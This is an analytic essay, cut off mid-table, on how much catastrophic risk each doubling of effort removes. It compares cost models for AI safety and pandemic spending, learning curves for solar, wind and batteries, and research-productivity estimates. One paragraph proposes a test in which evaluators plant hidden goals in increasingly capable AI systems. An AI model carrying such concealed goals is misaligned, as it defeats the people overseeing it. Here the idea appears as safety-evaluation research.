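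These values of s apply to the package as a whole and can't be divided among the three risks. About 94% of the itemised budget goes to biosecurity, while more than half of the baseline risk comes from AI. If work on AI turned out to be useless, the whole reduction in risk would have to come from biosecurity and nuclear policy.

An analyst who applies the assumed cut to a different set of risk estimates also has to decide whether to keep the absolute or the relative reduction the same. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method of valuing lives to forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and domain experts put it at 3%. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would be 26% of the superforecasters' figure but only 3% of the experts'.

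Shulman and Thornley expect returns to diminish steeply, partly because measures overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a monitoring network would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes 0.25.

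Overlap of this kind reduces returns less than the conversion formula implies. If every measure cost the same and halved the remaining risk, going from one measure to two would remove half of the risk that remained, and going from two to four would remove three quarters, so tractability per doubling would rise. The case for steeply diminishing returns therefore depends on the other reason given, that the best measures come first and the rest are much weaker.

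One reader objected that a package that only just passes the test may contain measures that fail it. The reply was that the main calculation uses deliberately cautious numbers, and that each measure would plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. Most of the increase in that ratio comes from assuming a risk reduction five times as large, which a sceptic about tractability has little reason to accept.

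Another difficulty is that the value of one safeguard depends on the others. The American Economic Association, summarising research on this problem, gives the example of a system to deflect asteroids. If the threat of climate change disappeared, people would be somewhat more willing to live with other risks, so the asteroid system would be worth less to them. This changes how much a reduction in risk is worth, but it does not change s.

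Shulman and Thornley also make an argument for the pandemic measures that relies less on unprecedented disasters. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1%. Reducing that risk by 20%, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Given the $3 billion that the United States already spends, this reduction implies a tractability of about 6%. The cost and frequency of such pandemics are based on very few historical cases. The 20% reduction is again an assumption, which they describe as easily achievable.

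## Cost models of AI risk reduction

Economists who model AI risk usually start from what a society should pay to avoid a disaster, while people in the safety field tend to start from what one more researcher or programme adds. Both groups have so far had to assume how much a given effort lowers the risk.

Some models assume the effect of spending on risk instead of estimating it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world with dangerous transformative AI to one where the danger is gone but people give up part of their consumption every year forever. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". The comparison assumes that giving up this consumption removes all the risk, so it shows how much safety would be worth but not how much safety money can buy.

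### Jones's spending function

The economist Charles Jones makes effectiveness explicit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of T years, and writes it as a function of spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here x is the share of income that each of N people spends on the problem, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is the effectiveness of spending. Because α is hard to interpret directly, Jones sets it using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on the problem. Then αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

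His baseline sets the risk at 1%, the period at ten years, and φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP would therefore lower the risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

Two of the inputs have outside support. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median risk estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 1% is cautious. Jones chose φ and ξ by judgement. In his simulations he draws φ evenly from 0 to 1 and ξ evenly from 0 to 0.99, which treats almost all levels of effectiveness as equally likely.

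### How much the model recommends

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

If spending is even less effective, the best level can be zero. Jones gets this result when either φ or ξ is cut to a fifth of its baseline value, and also when the initial risk is 0.1%. Across 10 million simulations, the optimum averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Fewer than 2% of runs fall in between, so a modest change in assumed effectiveness can move the optimum from a large programme to no spending.

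These optima look too high on Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values the life an average person will have left ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. In the March 2025 working paper, he seems to count the effects of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

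Charging for all ten years has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would then be correct for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5%. At the baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar would return about 42 cents, so the best level of spending would be zero. Heavy spending could still be justified if the surveyed researchers are right about the size of the risk, but not at the cautious 1%. The abstract of Jones's later book chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

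### The same calibration per doubling

Converting the calibration into s requires a current budget. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts AI safety funding at $110–130 million in 2024, so take $120 million a year. For US GDP, Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a summary of Jones's paper, equates 1% with $290 billion. On Jones's baseline, doubling the budget for ten years has these effects:

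| Yearly budget before doubling | Share of US GDP | Risk removed by the doubling (s) |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 0.0004% | 0.0014% |
| $29 billion | 0.1% | 0.34% |
| $290 billion | 1% | 3.2% |
| $1.45 trillion | 5% | 12% |

At today's budget, s is about 700 times lower than Wiblin's 1%, because Jones's function starts out with nearly constant returns.

Someone who expects the easiest discoveries to come first would draw a different curve through the same point. Raising spending from $120 million a year to a tenth of GDP takes 14.6 doublings. Ten years at that higher rate adds up to the one year's GDP in Jones's question, which removes a quarter of the total risk. If each doubling removed the same share of the remaining risk, s would be 2.0%. The same judgement about an enormous programme therefore gives either 0.0014% or 2%, depending on the curve, and the calibration gives no reason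 to prefer one over the other at the budgets donors face.

Jones also gives a quicker estimate that avoids this problem. He thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its value, or about 0.7% per doubling. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and 180 years of consumption gives 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion, more than 400 times the $120 million. A tractability below 1% can therefore justify an increase this large, even counting only the lives of people alive now, provided it holds for nearly nine doublings.

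### Computing power as the resource

AI companies could also shift computing power to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore increases the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

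Gan bases his figure for the productivity of safety research on a judgement. He takes a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% at full speed and 40% under stricter safety rules. He treats the stricter rules as a 12-month pause and calculates how fast safety researchers would have to learn for the pause to reduce the risk that much. If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress, and the extra safety work came early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. In a milder scenario, it would fall from 25% to 14%.

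These inputs limit how large s can be. At Gan's rate of learning, doubling the safety share throughout the 18 months, at customers' expense, adds at most 0.32 to S. That cuts the danger by at most 27%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 63% at best, so s is at most 15%. In the milder scenario, the chance falls from 25% to about 19% at best, so s is at most 25%. Equally productive research removes a smaller share of the probability when catastrophe is very likely, because the remaining danger still makes catastrophe probable.

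Regulators would also need a figure like this. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a regulator who promises to cap monthly risk and limit delay can keep both promises only if safety research is known to have some minimum productivity.

### Counting researcher-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that draw people into the field. The models measure a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), as the expected number with the programme minus the number without it. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool. Other years of work count for more or less, depending on the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic.

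The models appear in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Some of the results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
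| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The estimate that a $5,200 party produced 150 years of research is hard to believe, and a small error in how many guests changed their plans would alter it greatly. The Atlas Fellowship scores low partly because the model counts only technical safety research, while the fellowship had broader aims.

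In the models, research also loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so one year of work now is worth six years of work eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year of work now would be worth only 0.23 years of work then. The choice between these assumptions changes the value of student programmes relative to current research about 26-fold.

The modellers chose to stop at quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) because estimating the reduction in risk would have required strong assumptions about how research makes the world safer, whereas people can check fairly soon how many researchers a programme reached and what they work on. QARYs don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, so they can't be used to compare research with policy.

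### From a career to a reduction in risk

Several people have estimated how much an individual career reduces AI risk. In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, Taylor (2022) gave alignment researchers together a 10% chance of averting a disaster in scenarios where their work matters, then divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this was an average, and that with diminishing returns one more person adds less. They proposed using a percentage reduction in risk per doubling of all the work done so far, and said the results would be similar but slightly smaller if each doubling removed 5–10% of the risk. They gave no evidence for that range. Taylor added a correction to the spreadsheet.

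*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, reuses the range, citing the comment and taking 5% per doubling as its default. The student admits that nobody has measured the figure. According to a correction added in May 2026, the post wrongly attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose actual 2022 estimate was 25%. The student now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

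*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the impact of a career in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. It assumes logarithmic returns, a current field of 350 people, and a total reduction of 20 percentage points if the field grew to 100,000. Under these assumptions, one more career averts 49 microdooms. Since the curve begins with a single worker, reaching 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, each of which reduces the risk by 1.2 percentage points. Dividing by the total risk gives an s of about 6% if that risk is 20%, and 2.4% if it is 50%.

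The post gives two other estimates. If 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk and returns are constant, one more career averts 10 microdooms. If the existing 350 people already remove 10 points, the average career averts 286 microdooms, but the median is only 31, on the assumption that a tenth of the people do 90% of the good. The 286 is an average, so the objection to Taylor's method applies to it too.

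The student's model produces a far lower estimate, roughly one microdoom per career even with the corrected 25% risk. Its tractability of 5% per doubling is close to the 6% above, so tractability explains little of the gap. The student compares a career with 15,000 researcher-years of total work instead of 350 people, expects a new graduate to have only 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives, and assumes a 70% chance that someone equally good would have filled the job.

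Large funders might have better estimates, but they seldom publish them. A commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* argued that Coefficient Giving and Longview, which advises donors, gain little from publishing because they will get funded anyway and because criticizing colleagues is awkward in a small field. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, said in April 2026 that he and Marcus Abramovitch had published an analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety, but that Manifund was not preparing anything else.

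### Ten per cent, or far below one

Kwa's 10% baseline is the clearest optimistic number, although he proposed it for unsolved problems in general. The case for applying it to AI is that the field is young and has many avenues still to explore, an argument Hilton made without giving a number. In the formula for problems of unknown difficulty, 10% per doubling fits a problem that is certainly solvable and has three orders of magnitude of effort still ahead.

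The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more pessimistic. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quoted Rob Bensinger's summary of its view: "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". The quotation contains no percentage, but Kwa lists the lack of a plan of attack as one exception to the hundredfold range. If nobody knows where to begin, new researchers will mostly follow leads that never reach the core problem. With four orders of magnitude of resource growth still ahead, an s of 0.1% means about a 1.3% chance that this kind of work could ever succeed.

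The lack of a solution so far is only weak evidence that AI risk is hard to reduce. Another commenter estimated that 20 researchers working half time for five years had put in 100,000 hours without agreeing on a solution, or even stating the problem rigorously. That is about 50 full-time years of work, which a field of 1,100 people now completes in under three weeks. Suppose total effort has since doubled five times. If each doubling had a 10% chance of solving the problem, the chance of five failures in a row would be 59%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 99.5%. Continued failure therefore favours the pessimistic estimate by only 1.7 to 1.

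A more informative test would check whether safety methods keep working on stronger models. Evaluators could train hidden goals into a series of increasingly capable systems and limit safety teams to methods chosen before seeing each one. If the teams found more of the hidden goals each time research effort doubled, a figure near 10% would look reasonable. If their methods kept improving on familiar models but failing on the next generation, the pessimists would have a stronger case. MIRI could still reply that planted goals are easier to find than goals that arise in training, or that tests on controllable systems don't address the core problem.

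The two sides may also define the scope of the problem differently, since someone who rates alignment research at 0.1% could still expect far more from work on slowing AI development.

Tractability could be negative. One commenter on the student's post believed that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise, which sped up its development. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* cites Coefficient Giving's early support for OpenAI, which may have raised the risk of extinction. In reply to the commenter, the student suggested a 90% chance that a doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an expected s of 8%. The default settings in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, are less favourable. They give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 30% chance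 that the effect is harmful. If harms and benefits are the same size, the project's expected value is 40% of what it would be if any effect were beneficial. If harms are more than 2.3 times as large as benefits, the expected value is negative. The possibility of harm matters most to people who already think tractability is low, because a benefit of 0.1% per doubling disappears if there is a 2% chance that the same doubling raises the risk by 5%.

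## Learning curves in clean energy

The cost models for AI, pandemics and nuclear war all rely on assumptions about how much risk a programme would remove. Clean energy researchers can use decades of records to measure how far the price of a technology fell each time its total production doubled. This resembles tractability, but it relates price to production rather than risk to the effort devoted to a problem.

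### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production in the Second World War, reported that aeroplanes became steadily cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. *Wright's law* generalises his finding. If X is the total number of units ever produced, and b is a constant that differs between technologies, then

unit cost ∝ X^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production, X, multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

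At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If a product initially costs $100, five doublings of cumulative production, a 32-fold increase, reduce its cost to $100 × 0.8^5, or about $33. These are constant-proportion returns, since each doubling removes a fifth of the remaining cost, so the first saves $20 per unit and the fifth only about $8.

Early studies made a 20% learning rate look normal across industry. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues think those early examples were almost surely a biased sample.

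### Rates and current prices

Lafond and colleagues estimated b for solar modules at 0.38 from 41 years of selling prices, which is a learning rate of 23% per doubling. Earlier studies of solar modules average about 20%. For wind turbines, they estimated b at 0.071 from 19 years of data, a learning rate of 5%. The scatter in their data implies 95% ranges of roughly 16–30% for solar and 1–9% for wind. The wind figure is for turbines, not electricity, so it may not reflect design changes that let a turbine generate more.

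Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries had all fallen by close to 10% a year for several decades. Solar power now costs less than a thousandth of what it did when companies first sold it in 1958.

For batteries, McKerracher, who heads clean transport research at the analysis firm BloombergNEF, gives an average pack price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. That is a fall of about 16% a year, but calculating a learning rate also requires production figures. The rate would be 23% if cumulative production doubled every 18 months, or 29% if it doubled every two years. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest 8% drop to factory overcapacity, intense competition and a shift to a cheaper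 type of battery, and notes that metal prices rose in the same year. Overcapacity can lower prices without reducing production costs.

Nuclear power is the main exception. It expanded in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind have since, but Way and colleagues report that its costs rose, giving it a negative learning rate. They also found no decline in the cost of carbon capture over 50 years of commercial use, and inflation-adjusted fossil fuel prices are about the same as they were 140 years ago. Only a small minority of technologies have steadily falling costs, and Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among those that don't follow Wright's law.

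Even solar power does not get cheaper every year. According to IRENA, the International Renewable Energy Agency, it cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as in 2024, although the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity. Onshore wind fell to $33. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) cites an IRENA figure of $78 for offshore wind and reports higher costs for hydropower, geothermal power and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. If the new solar capacity raised the cumulative total by a quarter, a 23% learning rate would predict a fall in cost of about 8%. One flat year is weak evidence against the learning curve, since solar module prices typically deviate from it by about 15% in a year.

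The result can also depend on which cost people measure. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) shows that construction costs fell by more than 10% in a year for most renewable technologies. Yet electricity became 0.6% more expensive from new solar plants and 3% more expensive from onshore wind, because changes in financing costs, output per plant and the mix of markets outweighed the savings from cheaper equipment.

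### Testing forecasts on past data

A curve that fits old prices may still predict new ones badly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used *hindcasting*, which means fitting a formula to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. The six formulas it tested included Wright's law and a general form of *Moore's law*, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much is produced.

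Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Under every formula, errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Nagy and colleagues fitted an error curve on which a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

They also forecast future costs using solar prices up to 2009 and Moore's law. They expected electricity from household systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Interpolating between those gives about 3.5 cents for 2025. They said electricity from large plants typically costs two-thirds as much, which makes the forecast for large plants 2.3 cents. The actual cost, according to IRENA, was $44 per megawatt-hour, or 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double the forecast. Inflation explains part of the gap,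 and the rest is well within the expected error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be for Moore's law and checked the answer on 53 technologies. Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law. They treat each year's random shock as permanent, so a price that has drifted off its curve has no tendency to return. If production grows steadily, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly price changes, is

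σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the second from uncertainty about the learning rate. (They scale the result up somewhat because shocks in neighbouring years tend to resemble each other.)

If production of solar modules keeps growing at its past rate, their method predicts that prices will fall 70% over ten years, with a 95% range of 3% to 91%. The range is this wide even though solar modules have a long record and one of the most closely studied learning curves.

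That range is wide, but the models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010 to 2020, from nine modelling teams. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. Modellers had often set a minimum for future solar costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

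These tests have two limits. The researchers gave Wright's law the true production figures for later years, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They also drew most of their data from published experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues started from technologies that had already improved significantly. The results are good evidence that once a technology's costs have started falling as production grows, they tend to keep falling, but not that a new technology's costs will start to fall.

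### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Wright's law and Moore's law forecast about equally well because production usually grows exponentially, which makes cumulative production rise so smoothly that its effect is hard to tell apart from that of time. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if price also falls exponentially, b equals the rate at which price falls divided by the rate at which cumulative production grows. For solar modules, the natural logarithm of price fell by about 0.12 a year while that of cumulative production rose by about 0.32 a year. This gives a b of 0.38, whether or not production had any effect on price.

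Dividing the rate of improvement by the growth rate of cumulative production can give a misleading learning rate when production grows slowly. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, a measure of performance in milk production improved by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, which gives a learning rate of 83%. Cumulative production would take about a century to double at that pace, so the figure mostly describes a hundred years of progress in farming. Similarly, geothermal power has a learning rate of 47% because its cumulative output took 13 years to double.

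Lower costs can also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Research, larger factories and ideas borrowed from other industries can lower costs while production happens to be growing. Input prices also affect costs, and solar costs rose in the mid-2000s when key materials were scarce.

To separate these influences, researchers need a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. Military need determined output, which rose steeply and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. They used 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, and changes in unit cost for more than 500 products. For example, Ford's output of an armoured car peaked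 at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

Overall, they attributed about half the decline in costs to production experience and half to a general trend over time. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. If the same split held for solar modules, doubling production would lower prices by about 12%, and the rest of the observed 23% fall would have happened anyway.

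That split is an average, and experience affected some products much more than others. Other studies of wartime factories reached different conclusions. Mishina (1999) found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when production slowed, which suggests that scale mattered more than accumulated experience. Thompson (2001) found that much of the apparent learning in building Liberty cargo ships came from better equipment.

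### Separating research from deployment

Governments can make a technology cheaper by paying for research or by getting people to buy more of it, and Wright's law doesn't distinguish between the two. A *two-factor* model adds a second term:

unit cost ∝ X^(−b) × K^(−d)

K is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually calculate from past research spending. Cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) when production doubles and K stays the same, and by 1 − 2^(−d) when K doubles and production stays the same.

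Production and research usually grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the earlier example, costs fell to 33% over five doublings of production. If the stock of research doubled twice over the same period, the fall could be explained by learning rates of 13% for production and 19% for research, or by 19% for production and 4% for research. If both stocks grew at a steady pace, no amount of data from that period could show which explanation is right, even though the two imply opposite choices about where a government should spend its next dollar.

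Lafond and colleagues' literature review describes a study of renewable energy by Papineau (2006), in which the effect of experience shrank greatly once she allowed for a time trend. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found similar drops in some of their models. When they also included research, the time trend tended to absorb its effect, while the effect of experience stayed fairly stable. This is mildly encouraging for deployment but leaves the contribution of research unclear.

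Research and production may not be separate causes of falling costs. At a large chemical company, Sinclair and colleagues (2000) found that experience and falling costs were most closely linked in products for which the company had run dedicated research projects. They argued that high production makes research worth doing, since a cheaper process saves more money the more a company uses it. Funk and Magee (2014) found substantial improvement before technologies went on sale, when production experience can have contributed little. Research can also raise costs. Dosi and colleagues (2017) found that research-intensive industries in India often had negative learning rates, perhaps because their research went into better products instead of cheaper ones.

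Adding variables has not improved forecasts either. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined cumulative production with time. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Way and colleagues left research out of their model because nobody had properly tested multifactor models. The studies support spending on both research and deployment, but they don't provide a reliable figure for what doubling research alone would do.

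### From a cheaper panel to climate tractability

A 23% learning rate means that module prices fall by 23% each time cumulative solar capacity doubles, not that doubling the effort against climate change would solve 23% of the problem. If the world has 2,500 gigawatts of solar capacity and a new plant costs $700 per kilowatt, raising the cumulative total by 1% would cost $17.5 billion, well above the $6–10 billion a year that philanthropists spend on climate change. It would lower module prices by about 0.4%, or 0.2% if only half the learning rate is causal. Electricity sales would pay back much of the $17.5 billion, which is why commercial investors can supply most of this money and donors can't.

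Doublings are much cheaper for young technologies. A technology with only one gigawatt in existence might cost $3 billion per gigawatt, while its established competitor costs $1 billion. At a learning rate of 20%, it would become competitive once cumulative production reached about 30 gigawatts, and buying it until then would cost $11 billion more than buying the competitor. At 10%, it would need almost 1,400 gigawatts, and the extra cost would be about $240 billion. Halving the learning rate thus makes the programme 22 times as expensive, and the learning rates of young technologies are unknown.

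Way and colleagues have modelled much of what happens after deployment. They compared three scenarios for the world's energy system, in which fossil fuels disappear by about 2050, disappear by about 2070 or remain dominant. For each, they used Wright's law to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), then added the costs of other energy sources and the electricity grid. They repeated the calculation many times with different random shocks. The 2050 transition had about an 80% chance of being cheaper than staying with fossil fuels. It was expected to save about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any benefit to the climate.

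Strong data show that costs fall as production grows, though it is less certain that the growth causes the fall. Way and colleagues chose the amount of deployment in each scenario themselves, so lower prices don't lead anyone in their model to buy more clean energy. Emissions fall in the fast transition because they specified that clean energy would replace fossil fuels. A funder of clean-energy innovation mainly hopes that lower prices will lead people to buy more, and so needs an estimate of that effect, as well as of whether the funding changes policy in the first place.

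Here is what a complete model of an advocacy campaign might look like, with invented numbers except where the table says otherwise:

| Link | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million campaign persuades a government to support a young technology | 5% chance | Guess |
| The support doubles the technology's cumulative production | One doubling | Guess |
| The doubling lowers its cost | 11%, which is half of a 20% learning rate in logarithmic terms | Data from other technologies and wartime factories |
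| Lower cost leads to more adoption | 1% more for each 1% fall in cost | Guess |
| Adoption prevents emissions | 11% on top of the 1 billion tonnes it would have prevented anyway | Guess |

Multiplying these gives an expected 5.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide prevented, at about $1.80 a tonne. If the whole problem is a trillion tonnes of future emissions, the implied tractability is 3.8% per doubling when R is the $100 billion a year that 80,000 Hours uses for governments and grants, and 0.3% when R is $8 billion of philanthropic spending.

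The link supported by data adds the least uncertainty. Using the full 20% instead of half would roughly double the result, but the chance of changing policy could easily be ten times lower, and so could the emissions the technology would prevent. Cheaper energy may also lead people to use more of it, so some clean power would add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. Emissions must then be converted into harm. Way and colleagues considered values from $30 to $300 a tonne for the economic damage, but none of these figures is an estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe.

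### Deriving the curve from logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt showed that the law of logarithmic returns could produce experience curves. He needed two assumptions:

- Producers learn by doing, and the resources that go into learning how to be more efficient are proportional to production.
- Breakthroughs multiply. If each of two breakthroughs would halve the cost on its own, together they cut it to a quarter.

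The first assumption implies that doubling cumulative production doubles the total effort spent on efficiency. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort yields the same number of breakthroughs. Under the second assumption, a given number of breakthroughs always cuts the cost by the same percentage. If a doubling yields two breakthroughs and each lowers the cost by 10.6%, the learning rate is about 20%, because 0.894 × 0.894 is about 0.8.

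If production grows exponentially, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's law. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks computer chips and new drugs may follow the same law, although chips are famous for rapid progress and drug research for its slowdown. In both fields, exponentially growing effort produces successes at a steady rate, but each success in chip-making multiplies the earlier gains, while each approved drug adds one to the total.

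The derivation shows that experience curves are compatible with logarithmic returns. It doesn't make them strong evidence for logarithmic returns, because costs that fell with time alone would produce the same curves if production grew exponentially. It also doesn't explain why the cost of solar panels falls quickly as production grows and the cost of nuclear plants doesn't. One explanation is that complex designs are harder to improve, since changing one part means changing others. Way and colleagues say there is some evidence that modular technologies improve faster, but that modularity explains only a small part of the differences between technologies.

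### Problems without a repeated product

The second assumption could carry over to a catastrophic risk. If safeguards work independently and each halves the chance of disaster, their effects multiply, as those of manufacturing breakthroughs do. If each doubling also added the same number of safeguards, it would cut the risk by the same proportion. The first assumption is harder to transfer, because nobody produces a long series of identical treaties or alignment solutions and learns from each. People do gain experience, but the next treaty has different parties, and the next AI system may fail in a way the last one didn't.

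Nobody can plot a learning curve for the risk of an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, because nobody can observe that risk each year as a solar manufacturer can observe the price of a panel. Borrowing a learning rate from energy wouldn't help, since the rate was 23% for solar modules but below zero for nuclear plants, and people learned this only after building a lot of both.

Some tools for reducing catastrophic risk are ordinary products, such as masks, vaccine doses and tests for new pathogens. If the price of masks falls by 20%, a fixed budget buys 25% more of them, but how much the extra masks would reduce the risk has to be estimated separately. Production data can be missing even for products like these. Lafond and colleagues considered DNA sequencing, a fast-improving technology that laboratories use to identify pathogens, but had to leave it out because they had no production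 figures.

The forecast errors may be more useful to other fields than the learning rates. Even with 41 years of solar price data, the 95% range for the price ten years ahead spans a factor of about ten. Anyone who gives a narrower range for s in AI, without having seen any measurements of how AI risk responds to effort, should explain why they are more confident.

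## What past increases in effort achieved

The overall research workforce has doubled several times since the Second World War, AI safety has grown quickly from a small base, and private funding for nuclear security has recently shrunk. These records show what happened after effort changed, but it is much harder to determine how much of that the change caused.

### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their *research productivity*, the growth rate that each researcher produces. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that effort had generally risen while research productivity had fallen. In their best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s,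 or over four doublings of effort to keep the same pace. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their figure for the whole US economy, where research productivity halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort that often to keep growing equally fast.

As with crop yields, part of this depends on the units. A commenter in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' measure, but asks why that measure should be the benchmark. If output rises from 100 to 400 units while the number of researchers quadruples, and growth stays at 2% a year, the yearly gain rises from 2 units to 8. Each researcher then adds as many units as before, but only a quarter as much percentage growth.

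### The returns parameter

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare ways of turning such records into a number. They start from an equation introduced by Charles Jones, the economist who later modelled spending on AI risk:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is productivity or efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time, and β sets how much harder improvement becomes as A rises. The *returns parameter*, r, is λ/β. If effort doubles permanently, A will eventually be 2^r times as high as it would otherwise be.

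The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. More careful methods give similar answers for the US economy but very different ones for software:

| Field | Basis of the estimate | r | Effect of doubling effort on A |
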